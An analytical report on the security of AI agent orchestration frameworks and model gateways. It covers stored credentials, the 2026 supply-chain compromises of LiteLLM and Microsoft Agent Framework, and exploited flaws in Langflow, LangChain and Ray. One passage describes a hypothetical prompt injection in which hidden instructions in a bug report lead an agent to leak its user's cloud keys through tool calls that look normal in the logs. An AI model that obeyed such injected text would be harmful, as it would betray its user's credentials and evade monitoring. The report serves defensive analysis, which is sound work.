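# Security of agent orchestration frameworks: how exposed AI labs and deployers are

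## What agent orchestration software does and what it can reach

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next action and then carries it out, for example by searching the web, running code or sending an email. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, distinguish agents from chatbots by a loop in which the model's output triggers an action, the result goes back to the model, and the model produces the next step. Agent orchestration frameworks are the software that runs this loop. They pass messages to models, call tools, store what has happened so far and coordinate several agents at once. Examples include LangChain, LangGraph, Langflow and Microsoft Agent Framework. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADK Arena*, counted 51 popular frameworks for the programming language Python alone.

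Many organisations put a second program, a model gateway, between the framework and the AI providers. The gateway sends requests to many providers through one interface and holds the keys for all of them. Both kinds of software are mostly open source, so anyone may read, copy and install the code.

Agent orchestration software is not much use without credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. For example, an agent that cannot log in to the mail server cannot send mail. The damage from a compromise therefore depends largely on which credentials the software holds and what else is on the same machine.

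### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee tells the company's agent to read the five newest bug reports on a product and email a summary to the team. The employee signs in first. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this step at the payments company PayPal, where a developer presents a personal access token and a business application presents its own credential. Both are internal to the company.

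The framework then assembles the model's input, which includes the employee's request, standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools. It needs a database password to fetch the conversation and a key for the gateway, or for the AI provider if the company has no gateway, to reach the model. To run the tools later, it (or the tool program it calls) also needs a token for the bug tracker and a login for the mail server.

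The request next goes to a gateway, such as LiteLLM, a widely used open-source one that gives applications a single address for more than 100 providers. The framework sends a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway, and LiteLLM lets the operator set the models, budget and rate limits for each key. If the request passes these checks, the gateway attaches the provider's real key and forwards it. PayPal's gateway works the same way and never returns the provider's credential to the caller.

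So the gateway holds every provider key, along with other secrets. The setup instructions in LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* call for a master key, which can create all the others, and for a database username and password. The gateway also holds the salt key that encrypts the provider keys in that database. If the operator connects outside services for logging or alerts, the gateway's settings contain their keys too, as the examples in LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* show. Unless the operator sets a separate password, the master key also opens the administrator's web page. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* calls this shared login "a permanent, shared, cleartext admin credential" and recommends switching it off once named administrators exist.

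There is a security case for keeping provider keys in a gateway. Without one, each application keeps its own long-lived keys, and Sasidharan and colleagues listed this sprawl first among the problems they wanted to fix, because nobody has a central place to limit, replace or cancel the keys. A gateway provides that place, but it also gives a thief one target worth far more than any single application. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a malicious gateway can also search the traffic passing through it for other credentials.

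The AI provider checks the orchestration software's key, runs the model and sends back an answer. With a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay with the provider and its cloud partners, and nothing in the customer's system needs access to them. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model. PayPal runs some of these itself, on Google's cloud service but inside its own private network, so PayPal can reach those weights.

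In this example, the model first produces a request to use a tool. The framework then opens the bug tracker with the stored token, collects the reports and returns them to the model. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for plugging separately written tools into agents. After receiving the reports, the model produces the summary and a request to send the email. A developer can require a person to approve that last action, and Wang and colleagues count such approval rules among the six basic parts of an agent program. Coding assistants often have much broader access. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run with the developer's own access to files, commands and the network. Such an agent needs no separate credential for most things, because it can already open whatever its user can open.

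Finally, the software saves its state. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, distinguishes checkpoints, which record the state of one conversation, from a longer-term store for facts and preferences that should outlast it. In production, both are usually kept in a database. The gateway may also log requests and responses. According to LiteLLM's *Security encryption FAQ*, the gateway encrypts provider keys in its database but stores these logs as plain text. If one of those five bug reports contained a password, the password could now be in the log.

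### Packages, registries and release pipelines

Programmers write only a small part of the code they run. The rest comes in packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, each with a name and a version number. Public stores called package registries hold these packages. The main ones here are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, the language of most web software. A programmer types one short command to install a package, and an installer program downloads the code from the registry. Unless someone has fixed an exact version, the installer generally takes the newest compatible one.

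A dependency is a package that a program needs. If a company builds its agent on LangGraph, LangGraph is a direct dependency. The packages LangGraph needs, and the packages those need in turn, are indirect dependencies. The installer fetches these too, and the company's programmers may never have heard of them. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a count by Arafat across ten package ecosystems, in which one declared dependency brought in a median of 8 to 10 indirect ones.

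Installed code normally runs with the same rights as the program or person that runs it, so even a small package for formatting dates can usually read a gateway's keys if it sits inside the gateway. The gateway can also be a dependency that nobody chose. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* recounts how Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 while testing a plugin for the coding tool Cursor. The plugin had brought in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency.

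Developers keep their source code in a repository, often on the hosting site GitHub. When they approve a new version, an automated release pipeline tests the code, builds the package, often signs it, and uploads it to the registry. The registry authorizes the pipeline to upload packages, so anyone who gains control of the pipeline can publish under the project's name, and users will receive the result as a routine update.

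### Four places where it runs

A developer's machine at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models and holds their weights) can normally access source code and cloud accounts, and it stores the tokens for them. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) provides direct evidence of the source code access. It reports that malware hit two employee devices, through which attackers entered some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took what OpenAI called limited credential material. The repositories also held the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so the company had to replace them. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property. It did not say whether the two employees were researchers. The malware arrived through TanStack, a common open-source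 library that is not specific to agents, so the case does not show that attackers got in through an agent framework.

The stakes are highest in a lab's research and evaluation systems, since training jobs and weights may be close by. OpenAI's statement does not cover which frameworks its researchers use, or how the machines that run agents connect to the ones that store weights. An outsider can infer some of the access these systems need from what they do. A program that evaluates a model needs either a key for that model or the weights themselves, and a program that starts training jobs needs an account on the computing cluster. Whether a compromised framework could get from there to a copy of the weights depends on how the lab isolates its systems from one another, which an outsider cannot infer from the software.

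Huang and colleagues at Ohio State University and Microsoft published an evaluation system that gives some idea of what those walls can look like. They tested all 51 frameworks on four benchmarks, with an AI model writing the agent code. Each framework ran in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. The AI could read the framework's source code but not change it, and all model traffic went through one local proxy. They chose this design mainly to make the comparison fair and repeatable rather than for security, but the same separation would limit what one bad package could reach. Because it is a research set-up that reaches models through a proxy, we can infer little from it about systems that have a frontier lab's weights inside.

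A software supplier to AI labs can publish code that its customers will install, which gives it a wider reach than a contractor that may hold one lab's data. LiteLLM is the clearest case. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company accidentally exposed the master key to an internal tool on which it ran AI agents. It removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the company's tooling and took a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. A malicious release followed. The attacker did go through a tool for running agents, but what let them in was an old kind of mistake, failing to revoke a leaked key.

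**A deployer's production server.** A deployer is an organisation that builds on or runs AI models it did not train. Much can depend on one production system. By September 2026, PayPal's gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens (word fragments) a day across more than 100 models. The gateway can reach provider credentials and the text of customer conversations, although PayPal can block or mask personal data in a request before it leaves the company. Stealing weights would matter less here than at a lab, since anyone can already download the original open-weight models.

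PayPal built its own gateway after testing an off-the-shelf one and finding that it lacked features the company needed. Other deployers run the public software, and not always carefully. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that the cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments in its own data, and that in February 2026 it scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Of these, 294 (9.6%) still accepted the default master key, the most powerful key in the system. The sample leaves out gateways on private networks, so the rate across all installations may well be lower.

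### Three ways of failing

The first is a malicious release of a trusted package, in which someone adds code to one version of otherwise genuine software. On 17 November 2026 someone published two versions of Microsoft Agent Framework that contained a program for stealing credentials. Both were gone from PyPI within an hour, but the package is usually downloaded about 41,000 times a week (Read 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*). The program's targets included login tokens for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and for two services that companies use to build and release their own software (Kovacs 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*), so whoever wrote it evidently expected to find such tokens alongside an agent framework.

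Attackers who poison a package have to wait for organisations to install it, whereas those who exploit an accidental flaw in a gateway's genuine code can directly attack any vulnerable gateway they can reach, without credentials. Itai Goldman of Miggo Security made this comparison in SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. Delaying updates makes an organisation safer from poisoned releases but leaves it exposed to known flaws for longer.

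In the third case, an agent itself installs or publishes the harmful software. Wang and colleagues note that agents can now discover, install and invoke outside tools while running. No programmer has to choose the component beforehand, and possibly nobody looks at it. An agent with permission to publish could also pass harmful code on to other people.

### Ordinary risk or a distinct weakness

The incidents so far give a lot of support to the view that agent orchestration software carries ordinary software risk in a place where more is at stake, rather than adding a weakness of its own. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign behind the March compromise of LiteLLM "did not specifically target AI infrastructure"; it spread through general developer tools and reached LiteLLM that way. OpenAI's two laptops were compromised through a general-purpose library. Concentrated keys are not new either,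 since companies' software build servers have held them for years.

Chen and colleagues disagree, calling the security problem of agents "fundamentally different". Reviewers can examine the steps of ordinary software before release because programmers specified them in advance, whereas an agent's steps are determined while it runs, partly by text that strangers wrote. In their hypothetical example, a bug report with hidden instructions leads an agent to give away its user's cloud keys through tool calls that look normal in the logs. They also cite audits from 2025 that found exploitable weaknesses in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents.

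The two positions are partly about different failures. The argument from unpredictable behaviour is strongest when an agent chooses the software or acts on a stranger's text. It is much weaker when an attacker publishes a malicious update, because the update can steal keys whether or not a model is running. A rough test for any incident is whether the attack would still have worked if the agent software had been an ordinary package with the same access. The attacks involving the LiteLLM releases and the OpenAI laptops almost certainly would have.

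## Malicious releases of trusted agent packages

A supply chain compromise reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. AI developers faced this problem before agent frameworks became popular. At the end of December 2022, the team behind PyTorch, the most widely used library for training AI models, warned everyone who had installed its Linux "nightly" test builds with the standard Python installer between 25 and 30 December. An attacker had put a malicious package on PyPI under the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies, and the installer chose the attacker's copy. The malicious package collected keys and other files from the machines it reached. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

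In December 2024 an attacker got into the build system of Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software, and published two versions with a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Two more malicious versions followed within days, uploaded with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. LiteLLM suffered both kinds of attack in 2026, first through a stolen publishing token and then through a hijacked release pipeline.

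### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically inside their release pipelines, where it can often read the credentials used to publish. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP took over one of the Trivy project's automated accounts and released a malicious version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. These labels look like fixed version numbers, but whoever controls the project can point them to different code. A project that had asked for an old version of Trivy could get the malicious one the next time its pipeline ran.

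LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, someone bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline and uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

In that notice, LiteLLM said it believed the attack was linked to Trivy, but also that someone may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. BoostSecurity credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting LiteLLM's build service to the Trivy attack. A Korean summary of the later October incident, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), cites PyPI's security team as finding that the attackers uploaded the malicious versions with a token stolen through Trivy. PyPI can see which token made an upload, so its finding is probably the best evidence available.

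The malware looked for database passwords, login keys for remote machines, credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It also copied environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. LiteLLM did not list AI provider keys separately, but operators often store them in environment variables, along with the gateway's master key.

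The discovery was partly luck. Shortly after Callum McMahon of FutureSearch started Python with the new package installed, his computer ran out of memory and froze. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* attributes this to a mistake in the malware. McMahon published what he found, and the news spread through programmers' forums within the hour. PyPI quarantined both versions about 40 minutes after the first upload. Without the mistake, they would probably have stayed up longer.

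People were at risk if they had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or if other software had done so for them. LiteLLM gave agent frameworks and MCP servers as examples of software that might do this. The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service, people who had installed from source code, or users of the official container image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM builds that image with pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency so that new releases do not arrive automatically, and the image did not use the two malicious packages.

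LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to examine how it built and published its software. LiteLLM also compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found no sign of tampering. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed a check of the last 20 versions.

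### How many organisations March reached

Download figures for March vary widely in the press, and LiteLLM gave none in its security notice. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to the number of victims, because automated build systems often fetch the same package many times a day for one company, and one download onto a shared server can expose hundreds of people's credentials.

*Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) describes a much larger claim, published by the security company CloudSEK on 11 August. CloudSEK's reconstruction, based on stolen data that the attackers had left in public, listed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. Press reports named NVIDIA, Samsung, Cisco, Siemens and the London Stock Exchange Group, among others.

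The pipeline figure is hard to reconcile with a package that was available for 40 minutes, since it would mean about 180 new pipelines every second. In October, when a malicious LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for well over 90 minutes, Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, roughly a ninth of CloudSEK's number. CloudSEK may have counted individual pipeline runs, or its data may cover the whole TeamPCP campaign, including the Trivy release. The second explanation seems quite plausible to the extent that the data came from TeamPCP's general store of stolen material, because Trivy is made for pipelines.

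So the figures are best treated as CloudSEK's estimate of a large theft, not a count of companies that installed LiteLLM. An organisation named in such data has reason to replace its credentials, but the listing does not show that anyone used them. The March release did harm at least one company, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs.

### October 2026: LiteLLM's own pipeline

Seven months later, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published malware. The fullest account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), by Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Mateo Wang, an engineer there.

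The master key that the company exposed in May and failed to revoke belonged to an experimental tool, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, whose agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories. Removing the file that contained the key could not delete copies others had already made. The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform.

The attacker found a GitHub token on the platform that was far more powerful than the job required. An agent that proposes code changes needs permission to do that in only a few repositories, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation and had no limits on what it could do. GitHub treats tokens of this kind as having already passed two-factor login, so it did not require a second check even before sensitive changes.

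The attacker used the owner's token to steal more credentials from LiteLLM's automated build jobs, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates this theft to the evening of 10 October, UTC. The attacker also entered several other internal systems, looking mainly for keys to AI models. LiteLLM apparently didn't notice any of this for eleven days.

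On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a repository with almost the same name as the real one. The attacker first submitted an ordinary request for approval, which failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes to that part of the system. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the protection off.

A release still needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts it, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

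LiteLLM had relaxed the rule because it was putting out unusually many releases and backports, which are fixes added to older versions for customers who have not upgraded. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (LiteLLM, 2026) describes how, from 6 to 27 October, the company was also distributing a fix for a critical flaw privately to its paying customers before telling the public. It did this because attackers can now give a public fix to an AI model and ask what flaw it repairs. The private channel meant building, testing and publishing every release twice, and for three weeks the release engineers did little except backports. LiteLLM does not say that the private channel led to the relaxed rule, but the two overlapped in time.

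The malicious release, version 1.107.0, reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, about 4:40 in the morning in California, and the container registries seven minutes later. At 12:06 Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack. LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. The company then removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began to treat all its credentials as stolen.

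### The first explanation was wrong

LiteLLM posted updates during its investigation and later acknowledged that some of what it had written was inaccurate or incomplete. It left the original text online with a correction. According to the Korean summary, the early theory was that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. According to the final account, the token came from the agent platform, and the attacker got in with the key leaked in May.

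The difference mattered to customers because, if the token had come from a gateway's logs, everyone running a LiteLLM gateway would have had reason to worry about their own logs. According to the final account, the mistake happened inside the company.

LiteLLM also wrote on the first day that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". News reports repeated the phrase, but it fits poorly with Jensen and Wang's findings. The controls were not really independent, because the owner's token could override the protections on the release code and could also have changed the approval rule. The early description therefore made LiteLLM's defences seem stronger than they were.

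### Why the repairs after March did not prevent October

On 30 March LiteLLM announced a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks before publication. According to the Korean summary, the company also moved its releases to a separate repository and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which lets a named pipeline upload packages without the project having to store a long-lived publishing token. LiteLLM also began signing its container images.

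These measures were a sensible response to the March attack, in which a thief copied a publishing token and bypassed the pipeline. They made the pipeline the normal and trusted way to publish, but that helps only if an attacker doesn't control it. In October, a stolen token gave the attacker that control. The signature on the malicious container images was genuine because LiteLLM's own system had made it.

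Users who had learned in March that the official container image was the safe choice were let down in October, when it contained the malware. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images until 14:20 UTC. As with Trivy, existing labels had been reassigned. People who had pinned an earlier version by number were safe, as were enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

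The relaxed approval rule probably made less difference than it seems. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have loosened or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the logs, so a strict rule might have produced a clearer warning. But it is doubtful that anyone would have seen it, because the attacker switched off a protection before the release, in the middle of the night in California, and nobody stopped the release.

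The earlier failures mattered more. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route, and a token limited to proposing changes would not have given the attacker control of the pipeline. Both measures were possible with existing technology. LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, while the leaked key was still valid. Such a report is an outside audit of how well a company's security controls worked over a period of time, but auditors usually test samples, so they could easily miss one forgotten key.

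LiteLLM took up the same question on 30 October in *What we are changing after October 21*. By its own dates, its later announcements included changes to how often it releases new versions (2 November), a permanent private registry (12 November) and work with the security company Trail of Bits (23 November). In mid-November it also stopped signing its releases with a stored key that a thief could copy. This change alone would not have stopped October's attack, because the attacker had the pipeline do the signing.

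### What the October attacker wanted

The October malware searched more widely than the one in March. According to Cornelißen, who draws on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, it looked for cloud credentials, secrets from build systems, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and the AI provider keys in the gateway's own database. The malware also installed a backdoor that would let the attacker return. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) gives a shorter list that also includes AI provider keys.

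The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM. LiteLLM therefore told anyone who had installed the malicious version on an internet-connected computer to replace every credential that the computer could reach.

Martin reports Wiz's finding that, within about four and a half hours of the first upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz connected this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Martin says the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but 49,000 downloads do not necessarily mean 49,000 users, for the same reasons as in March.

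Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign was not aimed at AI infrastructure in particular. In October, by contrast, the attacker looked mainly for AI model keys inside LiteLLM's systems and then tested stolen accounts for access to AI models. This is some evidence that access to AI has become worth stealing for its own sake.

### November 2026: Microsoft Agent Framework

In the third case, 27 days later on 17 November, an attacker published the two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework. How the attacker was able to publish them is still unclear. That matters for judging Microsoft's response, because a stolen token, a hijacked pipeline and a dishonest insider require different fixes.

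The package's usual weekly downloads average about 240 an hour, and the malicious versions were up for less than an hour. A weekday hour may well be busier than average, but the number of downloads was probably in the hundreds, far below LiteLLM's in October. The damage per victim could still be high, because an attacker with one of the build and release tokens that the malware looked for might be able to poison another company's product, much as TeamPCP went from Trivy to LiteLLM.

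### Who was behind the attacks

Investigators linked the March release to TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker. Amazon has attributed much of the poisoning of open-source packages to a North Korean group, but that is not enough evidence to attribute these three cases to it. The search for AI accounts to exploit is consistent with ordinary crime, though a government's hackers could want the same credentials for other reasons.

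In the table, the time available runs from the first malicious upload to its removal or quarantine.

| | LiteLLM, 24 March | LiteLLM, 21 October | Microsoft Agent Framework, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Publishing token stolen through the Trivy scanner | Agent platform key leaked in May and never revoked, which led to the GitHub owner's token | Unclear |
| Time available | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes as container images | Less than an hour |
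| Who detected it | Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, after his computer stopped responding | Lidor Machluf of Upwind | Unclear |
| What was sought | Cloud credentials, remote login keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords, environment variables | The same kinds of credentials, plus AI provider keys, build-system secrets and browser passwords | Login tokens for Microsoft's cloud and for two services that build and release software |

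## Security flaws in the frameworks and in the servers that run them

Attackers can also break in through accidental flaws in genuine software, called vulnerabilities. Publicly catalogued ones carry a CVE number, such as CVE-2025-3248.

### Four weaknesses that keep coming back

Many agent frameworks run code that their users supply. In Langflow, people build an agent by connecting blocks on a screen, and they can edit the Python code inside each block. Running users' code is a normal feature of Langflow, so its safety depends on who can access it. *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 1* (Lahav, 2026) describes how Langflow's developers reused part of the editor when they built a way to share chatbots with the public, which let strangers run code, an ability meant for trusted editors. Other frameworks run code that the model writes. *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) describes a critical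 flaw in one of them, PraisonAI, which ran such code without isolating it from the rest of the machine.

Attackers can also exploit the way agent software loads saved data. Some of the formats in which the software saves its state can hold instructions as well as data. A program that loads such a file without checking it, a mistake called unsafe deserialization, may carry out instructions that an attacker put there. This mistake is harder to avoid in agent software because some of the saved data comes from the model, which may have copied it from a stranger's email or web page.

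Weak default logins are a simpler problem. ThaiCERT's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Langflow AI Development Platform Actively Exploited* warns that Langflow's default settings often log visitors in automatically, which is convenient on a laptop but dangerous on a public server. Similarly, Wiz found that almost a tenth of the LiteLLM gateways it scanned had the default master key.

Keeping many keys on one machine makes every programming error more damaging, though it isn't one itself. The security company Sysdig, which Callahan quotes, calls agent platforms "a trove of credentials in their own right".

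### Langflow

Langflow is one of the most popular agent frameworks, with more than 145,000 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub, and attackers have targeted it repeatedly. The table lists seven of its flaws that attackers have tried to exploit.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without logging in | By 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Take over the server without logging in | From 23 January 2026 |
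| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without logging in | From 18 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Run other users' agents after logging in | From 25 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Run code without logging in | By early August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Read files without logging in | From 19 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run code without logging in | By 1 September 2026 |

The best evidence on how quickly attackers exploit a disclosed flaw concerns CVE-2026-33017, a Langflow vulnerability that became public on 17 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* reports that Sysdig saw the first attempt on its honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) within 20 hours of disclosure, and the first successful data theft shortly before the 25-hour mark. Honeypots don't measure how many real companies lost data, but they show that someone was attacking Langflow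 servers within a day, so a company that installs updates once a week would have been too late.

Attackers are sometimes slower. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that a ready-made test for this Langflow flaw was added to a public collection on 13 July, but the company saw the first attempt to exploit it only on 19 August. By the end of August it had counted attempts from 275 internet addresses. Updating alone was not enough, because the files attackers could reach included the key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. An attacker who had copied that key could keep using it until the operator replaced it.

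Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws long after they are fixed. Langflow fixed CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, and CrowdSec first saw attacks on 23 January 2026, according to its *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026). In *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, was still warning of active attacks on 29 May, almost six months after the fix.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55255*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Langflow 1.9.2 fixed CVE-2026-55255. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, affected every version up to 1.10.0. Operators who installed 1.9.2 to fix the flaw attackers were exploiting in June were therefore still vulnerable to the one they were exploiting by August.

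Langflow's maintainers were sometimes hard to reach. The Hacker News reports that the security company Tenable tried to contact them three times in January and February 2026 about a flaw that let attackers write files anywhere on a server. Tenable published the details on 27 March, and ThaiCERT later reported attacks on a Langflow flaw that fits the same description. But when Lahav, a researcher at Rubrik Zero Labs, reported four flaws on 8 February, two of them critical, the maintainers fixed them all, the first after 33 days and the last after 82. Lahav showed that the flaws were real but described no attacks that used them.

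ThaiCERT cites a scan by Censys, a company that maps the internet, which found about 7,000 publicly reachable Langflow servers. Some owners had surely installed the fixes, so not all of these servers were vulnerable. The scan doesn't cover servers on private networks.

At least one group exploiting Langflow's flaws may work for a government. ThaiCERT says that earlier attacks were "reportedly linked" to MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group. *Extensive MuddyWater-Like Attack Campaign Against Middle Eastern Critical Infrastructure Detailed* summarises an analysis by Oasis Security, which found tactics consistent with MuddyWater's but did not attribute the attacks to the group. The attackers surveyed more than 12,000 systems and then chose targets in critical infrastructure in Egypt, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and India.

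The attackers used five known flaws, including CVE-2025-34291 in Langflow and one in n8n, another tool for building automated workflows. The other three were in unrelated products, so Langflow was probably just one convenient way in. According to the summary, the campaign began in February 2025, ten months before Langflow fixed its flaw. Either the year should be 2026 or the attackers added Langflow much later.

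### CISA's catalogue and whom it binds

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws it has evidence that attackers have used. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* reported the addition of a Langflow flaw, and a copy of the entry in thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability* gives the date as 5 May 2025. This contradicts Callahan's claim that CVE-2026-55255, which CISA added on 7 July 2026, was the first entry for any agent platform. CrowdSec counts six Langflow flaws in the version of the catalogue dated 27 August 2026, the latest of them added on 4 August.

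That number may have risen since. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on 1 September, and *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw in October.

Langflow's six entries in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue are a lot for one program. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalogue between January and 27 November 2026, including 22 for Cisco, which sells a wide range of network equipment and software. Langflow accounted for up to five of the 2026 additions by late August.

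However, a flaw missing from the catalogue may already be under attack. CISA had not yet listed CVE-2025-34291 when CrowdSec first saw attacks on it, and the August version omitted CVE-2026-33497 even though attacks on it had begun.

CISA's deadlines bind only US federal civilian agencies, which had three weeks to deal with the first Langflow flaw. Since June 2026, a new directive, BOD 26-04, has required these agencies to prioritize catalogued flaws and to check for signs of a break-in before applying the fix, according to thenote.app's *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog*. The directive doesn't apply to AI labs and other private companies, but they can use the catalogue as a warning.

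### LangChain, LangGraph and the LiteLLM gateway

Researchers found the flaws in LangChain and LangGraph, and there is much less sign of attackers using them. In December 2025 the security company Cyata disclosed CVE-2025-68664, a critical flaw in LangChain's core package. The flaw was in how LangChain saved and reloaded data, some of which a model could have written, and it could expose secrets stored in environment variables. Cyata presented it as a research finding rather than as the result of an attack.

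Callahan reports that two flaws affecting LangGraph's checkpoints, CVE-2025-67644 and CVE-2026-28277, could together let an attacker run code on self-hosted servers that used certain kinds of storage. LangChain's managed service was safe. Callahan mentions no attacks using either flaw.

In April 2026, attackers began exploiting an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. In this type of flaw, a program treats text from a visitor as part of a database command. SC Media reported that the first attacks came within 36 hours of the flaw's disclosure. The gateway's database holds its encrypted provider keys.

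CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue in early September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The same batch included a flaw in Starlette, a general-purpose web library. Langflow is built on FastAPI, which is built on Starlette, so an operator of agent software has to watch for flaws even in libraries that the software depends on indirectly.

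### Software closer to the weights

Flaws in some AI software can be more serious than stolen keys because the software runs on the machines that train models or answer requests with them, where the weights are in use. The best-known attacks on such software targeted Ray, an open-source program that spreads training and other heavy work across many computers. Its developers designed it for trusted private networks, and for years anyone who could reach a Ray system could generally submit work to it without logging in.

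In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023 to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency on the victims' expensive chips. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray was working as intended and that the mistake was exposing it to the internet. That argument has some merit, but the attacks continued, and in November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign that turned exposed clusters into a self-spreading cryptocurrency-mining network. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from the few thousand it had described in 2024.

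The attackers in both campaigns mainly wanted computing power. But someone who can run code on a training cluster can usually read whatever the training job can read, which may include the model. A frontier lab is unlikely to leave its main cluster open to the internet, so the more realistic danger there is an attacker who is already inside the network and finds that Ray requires no password.

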